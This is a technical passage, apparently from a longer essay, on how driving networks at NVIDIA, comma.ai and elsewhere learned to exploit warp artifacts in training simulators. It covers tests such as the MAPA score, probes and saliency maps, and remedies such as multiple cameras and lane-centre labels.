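The problem came from both the network's training and the developers' choices between versions. Bojarski and colleagues call their own work at the time "essentially human-engineered gradient descent". Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. The developers similarly adjusted the architecture and the data, keeping whatever raised the resimulator score.

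A simplified model shows how a useful score can turn into a misleading one. Let a network's resimulator score be $R + A$, where $R$ comes from reading the road and $A$ from reading the artifacts. Suppose that relying on artifacts costs as much on a real road as it gains in the resimulator, so that road performance is $R - A$. If $R$ and $A$ are independent and normally distributed across the candidate networks, with standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_A$, then picking a network that scores $g$ points above average changes road performance by an average of

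$$g\,\frac{\sigma_R^2 - \sigma_A^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

Choosing by score works while the candidates differ mainly in how well they read the road. If $\sigma_R$ is three times $\sigma_A$, a candidate that scores 10 points higher in the resimulator scores an average of 8 points higher on the road. Once nearly all the candidates read the road well, their scores differ mainly because of the artifacts. If $\sigma_A$ is three times $\sigma_R$, a candidate that scores 10 points higher in the resimulator scores an average of 8 points lower on the road.

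These numbers are invented, and the shortcut could harm driving on real roads more or less than they imply. But the model matches the order of events at NVIDIA, where the score was a good guide for years and then failed, even though the resimulator's basic method had not changed. The model also suggests that testing more candidates at that stage would have made matters worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a network that is exceptionally good at reading artifacts.

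### Cheating in a flat world

Leaning poles can't be the whole explanation, because networks also relied on artifacts in synthetic images of a flat world. Bojarski and colleagues think the networks used pixel-level effects that people can't see. Resampling traces would fit that description, but the visible empty strips at the edge of a warped image could also reveal the shift in a flat world. In either case, a resimulator that handled upright objects perfectly might still leave a cue that networks could use.

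The group's evidence for the shortcut is stronger than its evidence for how much damage the shortcut did. It offers only the description "less stable", with no road measurements from before and after, and several parts of the system were changing at once. For example, improving the steering controller to follow the predicted trajectory more faithfully exposed weaknesses in the predictions, so a version could drive worse for reasons unrelated to artifacts. But a better controller doesn't explain why a lane-keeping network would change lanes. The group later measured the effect directly with its MAPA score and often found values above 50% in networks trained with human-trajectory labels, before it switched to lane-centre labels.

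### comma.ai's "cheaters"

comma.ai ran into the shortcut while trying to stop relying on painted lines. Early versions of openpilot used detected lane lines to keep the car in its lane and used the network's predicted path only where the lines were unclear. *Autonomy* (Schäfer, 2024), a later post by the company's head of autonomy, gives March 2021 as the date of the first release that could steer well without being told to stay between the lines. Users had to switch the feature on.

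comma.ai needed a network that could correct its own drift, so it trained one in a resimulator, using human trajectories as labels. The resimulator added noise to push the simulated car off course and warped images as if the whole scene were part of the road surface. The trained network drove well in the resimulator, even with the noise.

On a real road, the network did not correct itself. The resimulator leaves a frame unwarped only when the simulated car is exactly where the recorded car was, which is by definition the correct path. So during training, a clean image always meant that the car was in the right place, and a warped one showed how far it had strayed and to which side. The network learned to judge the warp because that was much easier than working out where a human would drive in that scene.

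If a gust of wind pushes a real car 10 cm to the left, the camera image still has no artifacts. The network therefore treats the new position as correct and predicts a path that continues from there, so the next gust adds to the error.

comma.ai called these networks cheaters because they had learned to do well in the test without learning the task. Unlike the company's earlier network, which had trained on plain recordings, the cheaters had practised recoveries, but they needed a warped image to recognise when one was due.

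The account is a short explanation for users and possible recruits. It gives no figures for how far the cars drifted or how many networks behaved this way, and "never recovering" may simplify what happened. Comma.ai responded by limiting what the network could encode about the image, and it made lane steering without lane lines the default in July 2022. Even so, Schäfer described the quality of the training simulator as the biggest obstacle of the previous couple of years. By then the company had moved from the simple warp to a reprojective simulator, which also had flaws. He doesn't say how much of the trouble came from shortcuts and how much from unrealistic images in general.

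### One failure in different training loops

The three systems had little in common as networks, and their developers produced the altered images in different ways.

| | ALVINN | PilotNet | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | One layer of four or five hidden units | Deep image network with trajectory output | Deep image network followed by a smaller planning network |
| Altered images | Made during the human's drive | Made before training and stored | Made in a resimulator as the simulated car drifted |
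| Label | Steering towards the human's target point | The human's path | The human's path |
| Reported cue | Length of a smear | Distortions and probably pixel-level traces | Amount and direction of the warp |
| Reported symptom | Poor driving and larger steering errors on real images | Less stable road driving while resimulator scores rose | No recovery from drift on the road |

All three developers warped images as if the world were flat and adjusted the labels to match, so the pairing of images and labels is a more likely cause than any particular architecture. The reports are not fully independent, because NVIDIA's group took the idea of altered images from ALVINN, and comma.ai published its account after NVIDIA's. Each developer also described the problem after finding a remedy, partly to explain why the remedy was needed, and none supplied the failing networks for outsiders to test.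 Developers who never noticed the problem would have had nothing to report, so these three accounts can't be used to estimate how common it is.

The contrast between NVIDIA and comma.ai matters most for choosing a training method. comma.ai's network failed even though it had practiced closed-loop driving, so a lack of such practice may not fully explain the failure of NVIDIA's PilotNet, which learned from a fixed set of altered images. In a resimulator, the warp produces every off-path view the network sees, and the cue gets stronger as the car strays further.

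## Tests that show whether a network relies on artifacts

A test can expose the shortcut only if a network that relies on the artifact would steer differently from one that relies on the road. Many natural tests do not meet this condition. *Learning a CNN-based End-to-End Controller for a Formula Racecar* (2017) describes one such test from MIT's student racing team, which wanted a network to drive its car around a 400-metre track marked with cones. The training data came from about 28 minutes of human driving. To teach the network to recover when off course, the software shifted images sideways, filled the empty strip with the mean pixel value, and changed the steering label in proportion to the shift.

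On a steering scale from −90 to 90, a network trained without shifted images had a mean error of 18.1 on a set in which 85% of the images were shifted. Adding shifted images to the training data cut the error to 7.4. We would expect that improvement whether the network had learned to infer its position from the cones or to infer the shift from the strip.

The error on unshifted images rose to 1.4, compared with 0.1 to 0.9 for the team's earlier networks. This increase doesn't show whether the network relied on the artifact, since a network could lose some accuracy on ordinary images whichever cue it used for the shifted ones. The author admits it is hard to judge the augmentation without an accurate driving simulator. But cropping the edges off every image, in training and in testing, would have removed the strip and left most of the cones. An error that stayed near 7.4 would have been evidence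 that the network could perform the task without the strip.

### The same lane recorded twice

Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA designed a test that separates the two explanations. A human drove the same lane of New Jersey's Garden State Parkway twice, once near the left edge and once near the right. The researchers then ran the network in the resimulator on each recording and compared its average position in the lane.

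The lane is the same in both recordings, so a network that steers by the road should settle in the same place both times. The artifacts differ because they disappear only along the path the human drove. A network that steers to minimise them will drive left of centre in one resimulation and right of centre in the other. The parkway drives were designed to separate the human's path from the lane, which had happened by accident in the lane changes that first revealed PilotNet's reliance on artifacts.

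The group turned the result into a score for "model affinity to perturbation artifacts", or MAPA:

$$\text{MAPA score} = \frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{y_L - y_{\text{average}}}{y_{HL}} + \frac{y_R - y_{\text{average}}}{y_{HR}}\right| \times 100\%$$

Here $y_L$ and $y_R$ are the network's average distances from the lane centre, in metres, in the resimulations of the left-hand and right-hand recordings, and $y_{\text{average}}$ is their average. The human's average distances from the centre are $y_{HL}$ and $y_{HR}$. Positions are positive to the left of the centre and negative to the right.

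In the paper's example, the human drives 1 m left of centre and then 1 m right of it, and the network drives 0.5 m left and then 0.5 m right. The network's average position is 0, so the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{0.5}{1} + \frac{-0.5}{-1}\right| \times 100\% = 50\%$$

The network went half as far from the centre as the human did.

### Checking the formula

The group wanted the score to be 0% for a network that ignores artifacts, 100% for one that drives exactly like the human, and unaffected by a constant pull to one side. In the paper, the group tests the formula on only one example, so the arithmetic below is an independent check.

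A constant pull to one side cancels out. If the network drives 0.3 m left of centre in both resimulations, then $y_L$, $y_R$ and $y_{\text{average}}$ are all 0.3, both numerators are zero, and the score is 0%. A network that always drives along the left edge therefore also gets a perfect score, and Bojarski and colleagues warn that 0% doesn't mean the network drives well.

The score for exact copying is wrong unless the human's two offsets are the same size. Suppose the human averages 0.6 m left of centre in one recording and 0.4 m right of it in the other, and the network copies both positions exactly. Its average position is then 0.1 m to the left, and the score is

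$$\frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{0.6 - 0.1}{0.6} + \frac{-0.4 - 0.1}{-0.4}\right| \times 100\% \approx 104\%$$

With human offsets of 0.8 m and 0.2 m, exact copying scores 156%. The formula divides by each offset separately, so a small one inflates the result. A simpler ratio avoids this:

$$\frac{y_L - y_R}{y_{HL} - y_{HR}}$$

This measure is exactly 100% for a network that copies the human perfectly, whatever the offsets, and a constant pull still cancels out. When the human's offsets are equal and opposite, its absolute value matches the MAPA score.

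The simpler ratio also keeps its sign, whereas the MAPA formula takes the absolute value. Suppose the network in the paper's example moved opposite to the human, driving 0.5 m right of centre when the human drove on the left and 0.5 m left when the human drove on the right. MAPA would still be 50%, but the ratio would be −50%. Something in the recordings is still affecting where such a network drives, but a developer would want to distinguish this problem from that of a network that follows the human.

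These flaws matter little if the driver keeps roughly equal distances from the centre. An error of 4 percentage points is small compared with the drop in MAPA scores that NVIDIA caused by changing its training labels.

### What a score implies for the road

A simplified model connects the score to driving without artifacts. Let $y$ be the simulated car's distance from the lane centre and $h$ the human's. Suppose the network's sideways correction is the sum of a part based on the road, $-\alpha y$, and a part based on the artifacts, $-\beta(y - h)$. The car settles where the two parts cancel:

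$$\alpha y + \beta (y - h) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \beta}\,h$$

The ratio of the network's offset to the human's is therefore the share of the correction that comes from artifacts and would be lost on a real road. A network that scores 50% would correct a drift half as strongly there as it does when resimulating a well-centred recording, and one that scores 100% would not correct it at all, as comma.ai saw with its cheaters. Real networks may not simply add the two cues, but the model suggests why even a moderate score should worry a developer.

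The test averages over a whole drive, so long stretches without poles will dilute the score of a network that relies on leaning poles. It also provides little information about rotation, because the human drives parallel to the lane in both recordings, so the heading that minimises the artifacts is also the correct heading. A network could take all its heading corrections from artifacts and still score 0%.

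If the simulated car starts where the human was, a network that makes no corrections may stay on the human's side of the lane for a while and score above zero without detecting any artifact. Starting both resimulations from the lane centre would remove this ambiguity.

### Predicting the warp from internal features

Developers can also look for the artifact inside the network by freezing it and training a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the size and direction of the warp from the network's internal features. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes for a different purpose, to study a driving network's plans and its predictions about surrounding vehicles.

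A successful probe shows that a network's features contain information about an artifact, but the network may not use it. For example, comma.ai trained a network on plain recordings and found that its features still contained information about how an image had been warped. That network had never trained on warped images, so it could not have learned that a warp predicts a correction. The result was still a useful warning, because comma.ai planned to train a second network on those features in the resimulator, and that network could have learned the shortcut.

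In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes can detect information that a network doesn't need for its task. They used networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help. They then trained a probe to distinguish past from present tense using the networks' features. For one simple network, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data. Guessing would give 50%. Much of this information came from the word representations the networks started with. In a similar experiment with random starting representations, probe accuracy fell to around 60%. Many driving networks also start from features learned on other images, and those features could carry traces of image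 processing.

A network can fail to use even information that would help it. In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) studied three networks that steer a robot following a person in simulation. They suddenly rotated the robot so that the person left the camera's view. Probes could read the direction of large rotations from the networks' features, and a scripted controller given that direction turned back and found the person more often than one that guessed the direction.

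To test whether the networks used this information, Zlotnikov and colleagues rendered each rotation again in the opposite direction, leaving all the earlier frames unchanged. They then copied features from the mirrored run into the original one. When they copied only the component that the probe read, the robot's turn changed a few percent as much as it did with the mirrored rotation. The direction therefore barely influenced the steering, even though the probe could read it and it would have helped.

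*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control networks, sets out stages of evidence that developers could adapt to warps. The weakest is a probe that works on new images like those it trained on. A stronger result is a probe that still works, without retraining, after someone changes the input in a controlled way, such as giving the same frame a different warp. The strongest requires editing the features. If a linear probe reads the shift from features $z$ as $\varphi(z) = w^\top z + b$, the smallest edit that makes it read a different shift $s'$ is

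$$z' = z + \frac{s' - \varphi(z)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

If the steering changes to match $s'$, the network uses this component. If the steering stays the same, the network may still detect the warp from another part of its features.

A developer could run an experiment like the one with the robots on the two parkway recordings, taking a frame from each drive at the same spot and warping both to the lane centre. The road would look nearly the same, but the artifacts would point in opposite directions. Swapping the features that encode the warp would show how much the steering depends on them. Traffic and light would differ between the drives, so the experiment would need many pairs of frames. Neither NVIDIA nor comma.ai has published such an experiment.

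A complex probe may succeed by computing the warp from features that the network uses for something else. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists a control for this, which is to train the probe to predict random labels. If it learns those too, the probe is so powerful that its success in predicting the warp is hard to interpret. A linear probe may also fail when the network does encode the warp, because the encoding may be nonlinear.

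### Comparing a warped view with a real one

Difference images test whether the warp is accurate. To check their software for correcting camera placement, Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA photographed a scene from one known position and then from another. They used the software to warp one image to match the other's position, then subtracted the two. They took pixel values near zero in the result to mean that the warp was working.

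Comparing a warped image with a real photograph pixel by pixel is a good way to catch a software bug, but a weak way to rule out a shortcut. A pole one pixel wide and 25 rows tall fills 25 of the 13,585 pixels in an early PilotNet image. If the warp puts all of it in the wrong place, about 50 pixels change, less than 0.4% of the image, and the average difference barely changes. Sensor noise also differs between any two photographs, which can hide the slight blur from interpolation. A difference image also shows only what a network could use, not whether the network relies on it.

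Another test is to compare how the network steers when given a real off-centre image and a warped image that simulates the same position. PilotNet's recording cars already had side cameras that could supply the real image, and software can produce the other by warping the centre camera's image. A network that relies on the road should steer much the same for both, while one that relies on the artifacts should correct more strongly for the warped image. The size of that difference would measure the artifacts' contribution. A difference in some other direction would suggest that the warp had disrupted the network's steering without serving as a shortcut.

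The comparison works only at offsets where a camera is mounted, but simulators that render scenes from 3D models can place a camera at any offset. Jaeger and colleagues used one such simulator, CARLA, to collect training images from a second virtual camera, shifted by up to 1 m and rotated by up to 5 degrees, which captured true off-centre views without warping. The same setup could provide a correct view to compare with any warped one, though only for simulated scenes.

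### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that seem to influence a network's output most. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes the version NVIDIA built for PilotNet. The software averages the activity in the network's deepest image-processing layer, enlarges the result to the size of the layer below, and multiplies it by that layer's average activity. It repeats this down to the image, so regions that are active at every level end up bright.

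The maps looked reassuring because they highlighted lane markings, the lower parts of parked cars and the grass at the edge of the road, and mostly left out the lines of a crosswalk. But this method measures activity, not influence on the steering, so the group also shifted parts of 200 images sideways. Moving only the highlighted regions changed the steering nearly as much as moving the whole image, while moving only the background had a much smaller effect.

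The group enlarged the highlighted regions by 30 pixels before running this check, which made it less specific. PilotNet's early input was about 65 pixels high, so the region around a single bright point could cover nearly the full height of the image.

Saliency maps can miss a network's reliance on artifacts. The maps that safety drivers saw in the car came from real camera images, which contain no warp, so a network that had learned the shortcut could respond only to the road, and its maps could look sensible. Maps of warped images would be more relevant, but they show only which pixels influence the network, and the artifact often sits on the same pixels as the legitimate cue. If a lane line is bright on the map, the network could be using the line's position or its blur. NVIDIA's group had this tool by 2017, but the first clue to the shortcut that it reported, in 2019, was the accidental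 lane changes.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested saliency maps and other explanation methods on networks they had deliberately trained to rely on a planted cue. The networks classified X-rays or dog breeds, and the cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added it to clean images and checked whether the network changed its prediction to the category associated with the cue more than 85% of the time.

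When the tag was present and the researchers knew to look for it, the maps highlighted it. They also tended to highlight it for networks that did not rely on it, which is a false alarm. On images without the tag, the maps did not reliably show that a network relied on it. None of the map methods reliably detected reliance on blur, the planted cue most like the pixel-level traces in a warped road image.

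Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend the dog-breed networks for use. People who did not know about the possible cues failed to reject the networks that relied on them, whichever method they used. Among those who did know, only the group using a method that tests for a named concept rejected those networks.

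The researchers' check for reliance on artifacts may be more useful to a driving developer than the maps. An equivalent test would tilt the poles in an unshifted road image, leave the road unchanged, and measure any change in the steering. The test is easy to run and shows whether the network actually uses the artifact, but it covers only artifacts that someone has thought of.

### Simulators with different artifacts

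A network that relies on a simulator's artifacts should score worse in a simulator that doesn't produce them. Goff and colleagues tested their networks in MetaDrive, which draws each view from a 3D scene, so its images contain no artifacts that reveal the distance to a recorded path. In 24 scenarios on straights and bends, the car started slightly out of place, and the network had to bring it to a position where a human would drive. A network that relied on artifacts, as one of comma.ai's did, would make no correction.

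A pass shows that the network can correct its position without the training artifacts, but a network that fails may have needed the artifacts, handled the simple graphics poorly, or never learned to recover. The network that Goff and colleagues trained only on recorded driving failed most of these scenarios, although it had the lowest error of the three on recorded human trajectories. It had no simulator artifacts to learn from, so its failures have another cause.

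The second simulator must also be new to the network. *LaWanle* (2026), which tests how driving networks handle simple turns, leaves out CARLA benchmarks because networks can overfit to CARLA's game-engine images and small set of scripted scenes.

Testing a network in a second simulator may not reveal reliance on artifacts if both simulators are built from recorded drives. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot by training part of it in a simulator called AlpaSim. Without further training, the network was also among the leaders in two other simulators, HUGSIM and Odyssey, which is evidence that it doesn't rely on the quirks of one program. But all three simulators reconstruct real scenes from camera recordings, and these reconstructions tend to get worse away from the recorded path. The recovery labels also depended partly on that path, because they led back to the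 centre of the route, shifted by up to half a metre to match the human driver's position. An artifact shared by all three simulators could therefore have helped the network predict the labels and raised all three scores. Gao and colleagues report no evidence that this happened, but good scores in three simulators of the same kind can't rule it out.

### Road trials

A road trial is the only test in which the shortcut can't help the network. But serious failures are rare, so one long trip can't show which of two good networks is better. PilotNet once drove from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, about 1,300 km, with a single intervention on the highway. If interventions occur at random at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the true average distance between them runs from about 230 km to more than 50,000 km.

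A car can also drive well despite faults in its network. Bad labels sometimes made PilotNet's predicted path jump back and forth between frames, but the car still drove reasonably well because it responded too slowly to follow each jump. A weak correction could likewise go unnoticed on a calm day and show up only in a crosswind.

Data from customers covers far more driving but measures lane keeping less directly. Goff and colleagues collected about two months of trips from 500 openpilot users and reported the share of time and distance driven with the system engaged. Drivers may switch it off for many reasons besides poor lane keeping. Both networks in the comparison also had protection against the shortcut, so the comparison did not include a network known to rely on it.

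A short test for this fault would be more informative than a long ordinary drive. On a closed road, a safety driver could place the car 30 cm to one side of the lane centre, pointing straight ahead, and hand the steering to the network. A network that steers by the road should bring the car back within a few seconds, while one that depends on artifacts should continue parallel to the lane. Repeating this from both sides, and with the car turned a few degrees, would test the rotations missing from the parkway drives. NVIDIA's group could have done this on the few miles of private road at its office.

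## Training with several cameras and natural variation in lane position

Measuring the warp doesn't help a network if the warp no longer predicts the label. NVIDIA's group tried to make the warp less predictive by varying which of the car's cameras supplied each training image and by replacing human-trajectory labels with lane-centre labels. The group kept the flat-world warp, so poles still lean in the training images, but the lean predicts the correct path less reliably.

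### Images from several cameras

PilotNet's recording cars typically carried three cameras at different positions across the car. For each training example, the software picks one camera at random and warps its image to show the view from a target position. Suppose that position is 30 cm to the right of the path the car actually took. The software has to move the view 30 cm to the right if it picked a camera in the middle of the car, but 20 cm to the left if it picked one mounted 50 cm to the right, which makes the poles lean the other way. Both images have the same label and show the road the same way, so a network that estimates its position from the lean alone will get at least one of them wrong.

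Bojarski and colleagues present this training method as a way to discourage the network from linking the distortions to the car's position, but they don't test it separately. They don't compare networks trained with one camera and with three, or say how many cameras supplied images for the networks that learned the shortcut. NVIDIA's 2016 system already used side cameras, so those later networks may have been trained with them too. If so, extra cameras were not enough to prevent the shortcut.

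### Labels that ignore where the human drove

The human drivers' position in the lane varies, typically with a standard deviation of 20 cm. With human-trajectory labels, this variation makes the road an unreliable predictor of the correction. With lane-centre labels, the road shows exactly the distance that the label requires, and the variation makes the artifact unreliable instead.

For example, suppose an image is warped to simulate a viewpoint 30 cm further left, and the label leads back to the lane centre. If the human was driving 20 cm left of the centre, the label leads 50 cm to the right, but if the human was 20 cm right of it, the label leads only 10 cm to the right. The poles lean identically in both images, so only the lane's position indicates which correction is correct.

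Bojarski and colleagues checked the effect with their MAPA score, which measures how strongly a network follows the recorded human's lane position in the resimulator. Networks trained with human-trajectory labels often scored above 50%. Those trained with lane-centre labels scored below 5%, and the group describes these networks' performance on the road as excellent.

A gap that wide is unlikely to be measurement noise, but the paper gives no sample sizes or error bars. It also uses the word "often" without giving the number of networks with human-trajectory labels that scored low. The group had optimised the high-scoring networks to drive a long way between failures in the resimulator, and that process can itself favour the shortcut. The paper doesn't say whether the group had optimised the lane-centre networks as hard, so the labels may not account for the whole drop.

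The road result is harder to use because the paper gives no figure for it. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the best PilotNet of mid-2020 averaged about 500 km on highways between human takeovers, compared with about 10 km for early versions in the centre lane of the Garden State Parkway. But the group changed much more than the labels in those years, so this improvement can't show how much the labels contributed. For example, giving the network a sharper view of the distant road increased the distance between failures by 50% in the resimulator.

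### How much each change weakens the shortcut

An idealised calculation, which is not NVIDIA's, helps to separate the two remedies. Measure all positions in metres, with right as positive. Let $t$ be the target shift, meaning the distance from the recorded path to the simulated view. Let $c$ be the position of the chosen camera on the car, and $d$ the human's offset from the lane centre. Suppose the network can read both cues perfectly:

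- The artifact shows how far the software moved the view, which is $t - c$.
- The road shows how far the view is from the lane centre, which is $t + d$.

The network must infer the target shift $t$ if the labels come from the human trajectory, or $t + d$ if they come from the lane centre, where $d$ is the human driver's offset from the centre. If $t$ is uniform between −1 and 1 m, its variance is 1/3 m². Cameras at −0.5, 0 and +0.5 m, chosen equally often, give a camera position with a variance of 1/6 m². If $d$ has a standard deviation of 20 cm, its variance is 0.04 m². The target shift, camera position and driver's offset are independent.

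With human-trajectory labels and three cameras, the artifact and the road are two noisy measurements of $t$. The best linear prediction from both has a typical error of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_t^2 + 1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_d^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3 + 6 + 25}} \approx 0.17\ \text{m}$$

Leaving out the 25 gives the error for the artifact alone, and leaving out the 6 gives the error for the road alone. The same method works for the other cases.

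| Label | Cameras | Artifact alone | Road alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trajectory | One | 0 m | 0.19 m | 0 m |
| Human trajectory | Three | 0.33 m | 0.19 m | 0.17 m |
| Lane centre | One | 0.20 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Lane centre | Three | 0.39 m | 0 m | 0 m |

With one camera and human-trajectory labels, a network can predict the label exactly from the artifact, and the road adds no information. Adding two cameras makes the artifact less predictive than the road, but a network that uses both cues still predicts the label slightly better than one that uses only the road. Training would therefore still reward some reliance on the artifact. Lane-centre labels remove that reward even with one camera, because the network can predict them exactly from the road.

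The extra cameras still greatly change how the car would drive. The best linear rule for three cameras multiplies the reading from the road by 0.74 and the reading from the artifact by 0.18. On a real road, where there is no warp, a car following this rule would correct about three quarters of any drift, while a car following the one-camera rule would correct none.

The three-camera rule would score about 19% on MAPA, well below the scores above 50% that NVIDIA often saw with human-trajectory labels. In this model, a score of 50% requires the outer cameras to be only about 25 cm from the middle one. NVIDIA doesn't report its camera spacing. Its high-scoring networks may have trained on closely spaced cameras or a single one, or they may have learned to tell the cameras apart.

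DAVE-2 chose the nearest camera for each warp instead of a random one. With the camera positions in this example, that would limit each warp to half a metre, compared with up to 1.5 m for random choice, and so make the distortions smaller. A network relying on the artifact alone would still have at least as much error as with random choice, so the remedy depends more on having several cameras than on choosing among them at random.

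#### When the lane is hard to see

The zeros in the lane-centre rows hold only if the network estimates the lane centre perfectly. If its estimate is typically off by 10 cm, the artifact becomes useful again because it provides a second estimate. With one camera, the best linear rule takes 20% of its correction from the artifact. With three cameras, that share falls to about 4%. Lane-centre labels therefore work better when combined with several cameras, even though the labels would be enough if the network's estimate were perfect.

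For the same reason, NVIDIA's scores below 5% may not apply to every road. A network that locates a highway lane to within a few centimetres might rely more on artifacts when trained on roads with worn markings or snow. The parkway test, which used a multi-lane highway, would not reveal this.

The 20 cm figure is uncertain, because the human drivers' precision score corresponds to a typical distance of 34 cm from the lane centre. Both figures could be right if drivers also tend to keep to one side, or if the figures describe different recordings. If the true spread were 34 cm, the road would predict human-trajectory labels even less accurately, with an error of 0.29 m, and the artifact would predict lane-centre labels less accurately.

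### Can the network recognise the camera?

Using several cameras hides the target shift $t$ only if the network cannot identify which camera took the picture. Otherwise, it can add that camera's position to the measured warp and recover $t$ exactly, as it could with a single camera.

A network can learn to identify which camera took an image. In its first experiment, the PilotNet group mounted three GoPro cameras on the bonnet of a car and trained a network to tell whether an image came from the left, centre or right one. The group chose this task as a simple trial before attempting anything harder, and the network learned it.

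The experiment probably made it easier to recognize which camera took an image than it would be in PilotNet's later training data. The images were not warped to a common position, so the lane looked different from each camera. Later software also corrected lens distortion and cropped away the sky. But these steps may not remove traces of the individual camera, such as its noise or a smudge on the windscreen in front of it. Ramos and colleagues identified a camera's maker from image features more often than chance, although that is a different task from telling apart three cameras of the same make on one car.

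A network may not even need such traces. Subtracting the warp from the position shown by the road leaves

$$(t + d) - (t - c) = c + d$$

which is the camera's position on the car plus the human's wandering. With cameras 50 cm apart and a wander of 20 cm, guessing the camera nearest to this value would be right about 86% of the time. Neural networks can learn nonlinear rules of this kind. With three cameras and human-trajectory labels, the best rule of any kind would have a typical error of about 0.14 m using both cues, compared with 0.18 m using the road alone. The advantage of using the artifact is therefore larger than the linear calculation suggests.

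Placing the cameras closer together would make them harder to tell apart, but the warp would then predict the shift better. Adding more cameras at irregular spacings would partly avoid this trade-off. Swapping the camera units between drives would remove the correlation between a unit's noise and its position, but each position would still be behind the same part of the windscreen.

Lane-centre labels are much less vulnerable to this problem. A network that recognised every camera could determine the target shift exactly, but it would still have to estimate how far the human was from the lane centre. If it used no information from the road, its typical error would be 0.20 m, the same as with one camera. The camera and the warp reveal nothing about the human's position in the lane, unless the drivers have habits that a network can recognise, such as always keeping right on a familiar stretch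 of road.

### What lane-centre labels cost

Human-trajectory labels take almost no manual work, because software can calculate them from data that the car records anyway, whereas lane-centre labels require people to mark the lane edges. NVIDIA still used the car's recorded motion for the height of the path, but not for its sideways position. One PilotNet experiment used 260 hours of training data and 80 hours of test data, which gives some idea of how much video a group might have to label.

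The labels also need checking. Bojarski and colleagues report that a few mislabelled segments at critical points could cause unexpected failures. At NVIDIA, several labellers reviewed each other's work, and software flagged places in the new data where a trained PilotNet's path differed greatly from the label. The most experienced labellers then examined those places. Comparing labels with the network's path is a good way to catch isolated mistakes, but it would probably miss a mistake that labellers made consistently, because the network would have learned it from earlier labels.

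On some roads, the lane centre isn't well defined. For example, a residential street may have no markings and a row of parked cars along one side. A labeller then has to decide whether the usable lane ends at the kerb or at the cars, and two careful people may disagree. PilotNet's developers tagged unmarked roads as a separate road type and had the network predict lane boundaries there too, but they don't report MAPA scores for those roads.

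Snow makes the problem worse because it hides the edges of the road. A driver's path may then be better evidence of where to drive than a labeller's guess about where the edges are. PilotNet drove a snow-covered road in New Jersey in 2018, before the group traced the system's 2019 problems to human-trajectory labels.

Good drivers also leave the centre on purpose. They move over for a cyclist or a lorry that is close to the line, and they steer around potholes. Training on lane-centre labels teaches the network to correct these movements as if they were errors. If the human has moved 40 cm to the left to pass a cyclist, the network learns to steer 40 cm back towards the cyclist. NVIDIA's labellers marked events such as avoiding an obstacle, so developers can filter those clips out, but this removes examples of good driving along with the wrong labels.

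These drawbacks matter most to developers who want to learn from ordinary driving without labelled lane edges, as comma.ai did. Averaging many drivers' paths along the same stretch of road might be a compromise. Each driver's distance from the average path would vary independently of the warp, much as distance from the lane centre does, and nobody would have to label the lane edges. But the average would still miss responses to a particular cyclist or parked car, and computing it would require accurate positioning and repeated recordings of each road.

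### Off-path views that need no warp

A camera physically offset from the path takes pictures without warp artifacts. The simplest way to get such pictures is to use the side cameras' images unaltered, but developers then have no images from positions between the cameras.

*Augmenting Imitation Experience via Equivariant Representations* (Sharma, Kuwajerwala and Shkurti, 2021) compares networks trained with and without side cameras. In one test in the CARLA simulator, the network trained on three cameras needed 4 interventions and was on average 2.25 m from the intended path, compared with 8 interventions and 4.00 m for the network trained on the centre camera alone. A Husky robot with cameras 25 cm apart strayed from a path of more than 500 m once when its network was trained on all three cameras, and nine times when it was trained on the centre camera alone.

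These counts are small, and the advantage shrank as the networks got more practice through DAgger. The labels also contained a possible shortcut unrelated to warping. In CARLA, a fixed amount was added to the steering label of every image from the left camera and subtracted from the label of every image from the right camera. A network could therefore have learned the correction by recognising the camera, without using the car's position on the road. This shortcut would not have helped it drive with the centre camera, so the improvement suggests that the networks learned at least something useful from the side views.

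Sharma and colleagues also trained the steering network without side-camera images. They trained a separate network to predict a side view's features from the centre camera's features. The steering network then learned from the predicted features, without any image warping. It needed 5 interventions in CARLA, and the robot strayed once. Predicted features may have their own artifacts, though. If they differ consistently from real ones, a steering network could learn to recognise them and apply the matching correction. The researchers did not test for this.

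Side cameras can also improve test data. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) examined how well a network's errors on recorded images predict its driving quality. Using test images from three cameras raised the correlation to as much as 0.77. Real off-centre views at least require the network to make corrections, which an ordinary recording of good driving rarely does.

#### Disturbing the car during recording

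Codevilla and colleagues turned their side cameras 30 degrees away from the centre one, and networks trained with only these extra views were not robust. This may be because such views differ greatly from what a camera sees after a small drift. The researchers added recordings in which software disturbed the steering and the driver corrected the error. Only about 12 minutes of their two hours of simulated driving contained disturbances, partly because correcting them exhausted the driver.

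They trained one network with these recordings and one without, and tested each on 50 routes in the training town and 50 in a new town. A route counted as completed if the car reached its goal within a time limit. They also tested both kinds of training on a model truck. Jaeger and colleagues took another approach, described below. The table gives the main results for both approaches.

| Source of off-path views | Measure | Without | With |
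|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances during recording | Routes completed, training town | 56% | 88% |
| Disturbances during recording | Routes completed, new town | 22% | 64% |
| Disturbances during recording | Interventions per run, model truck | 8.67 | 0.67 |
| Displaced camera | Collisions with fixed objects per km, training towns | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Displaced camera | Collisions with fixed objects per km, new towns | 0.55 | 0.10 |

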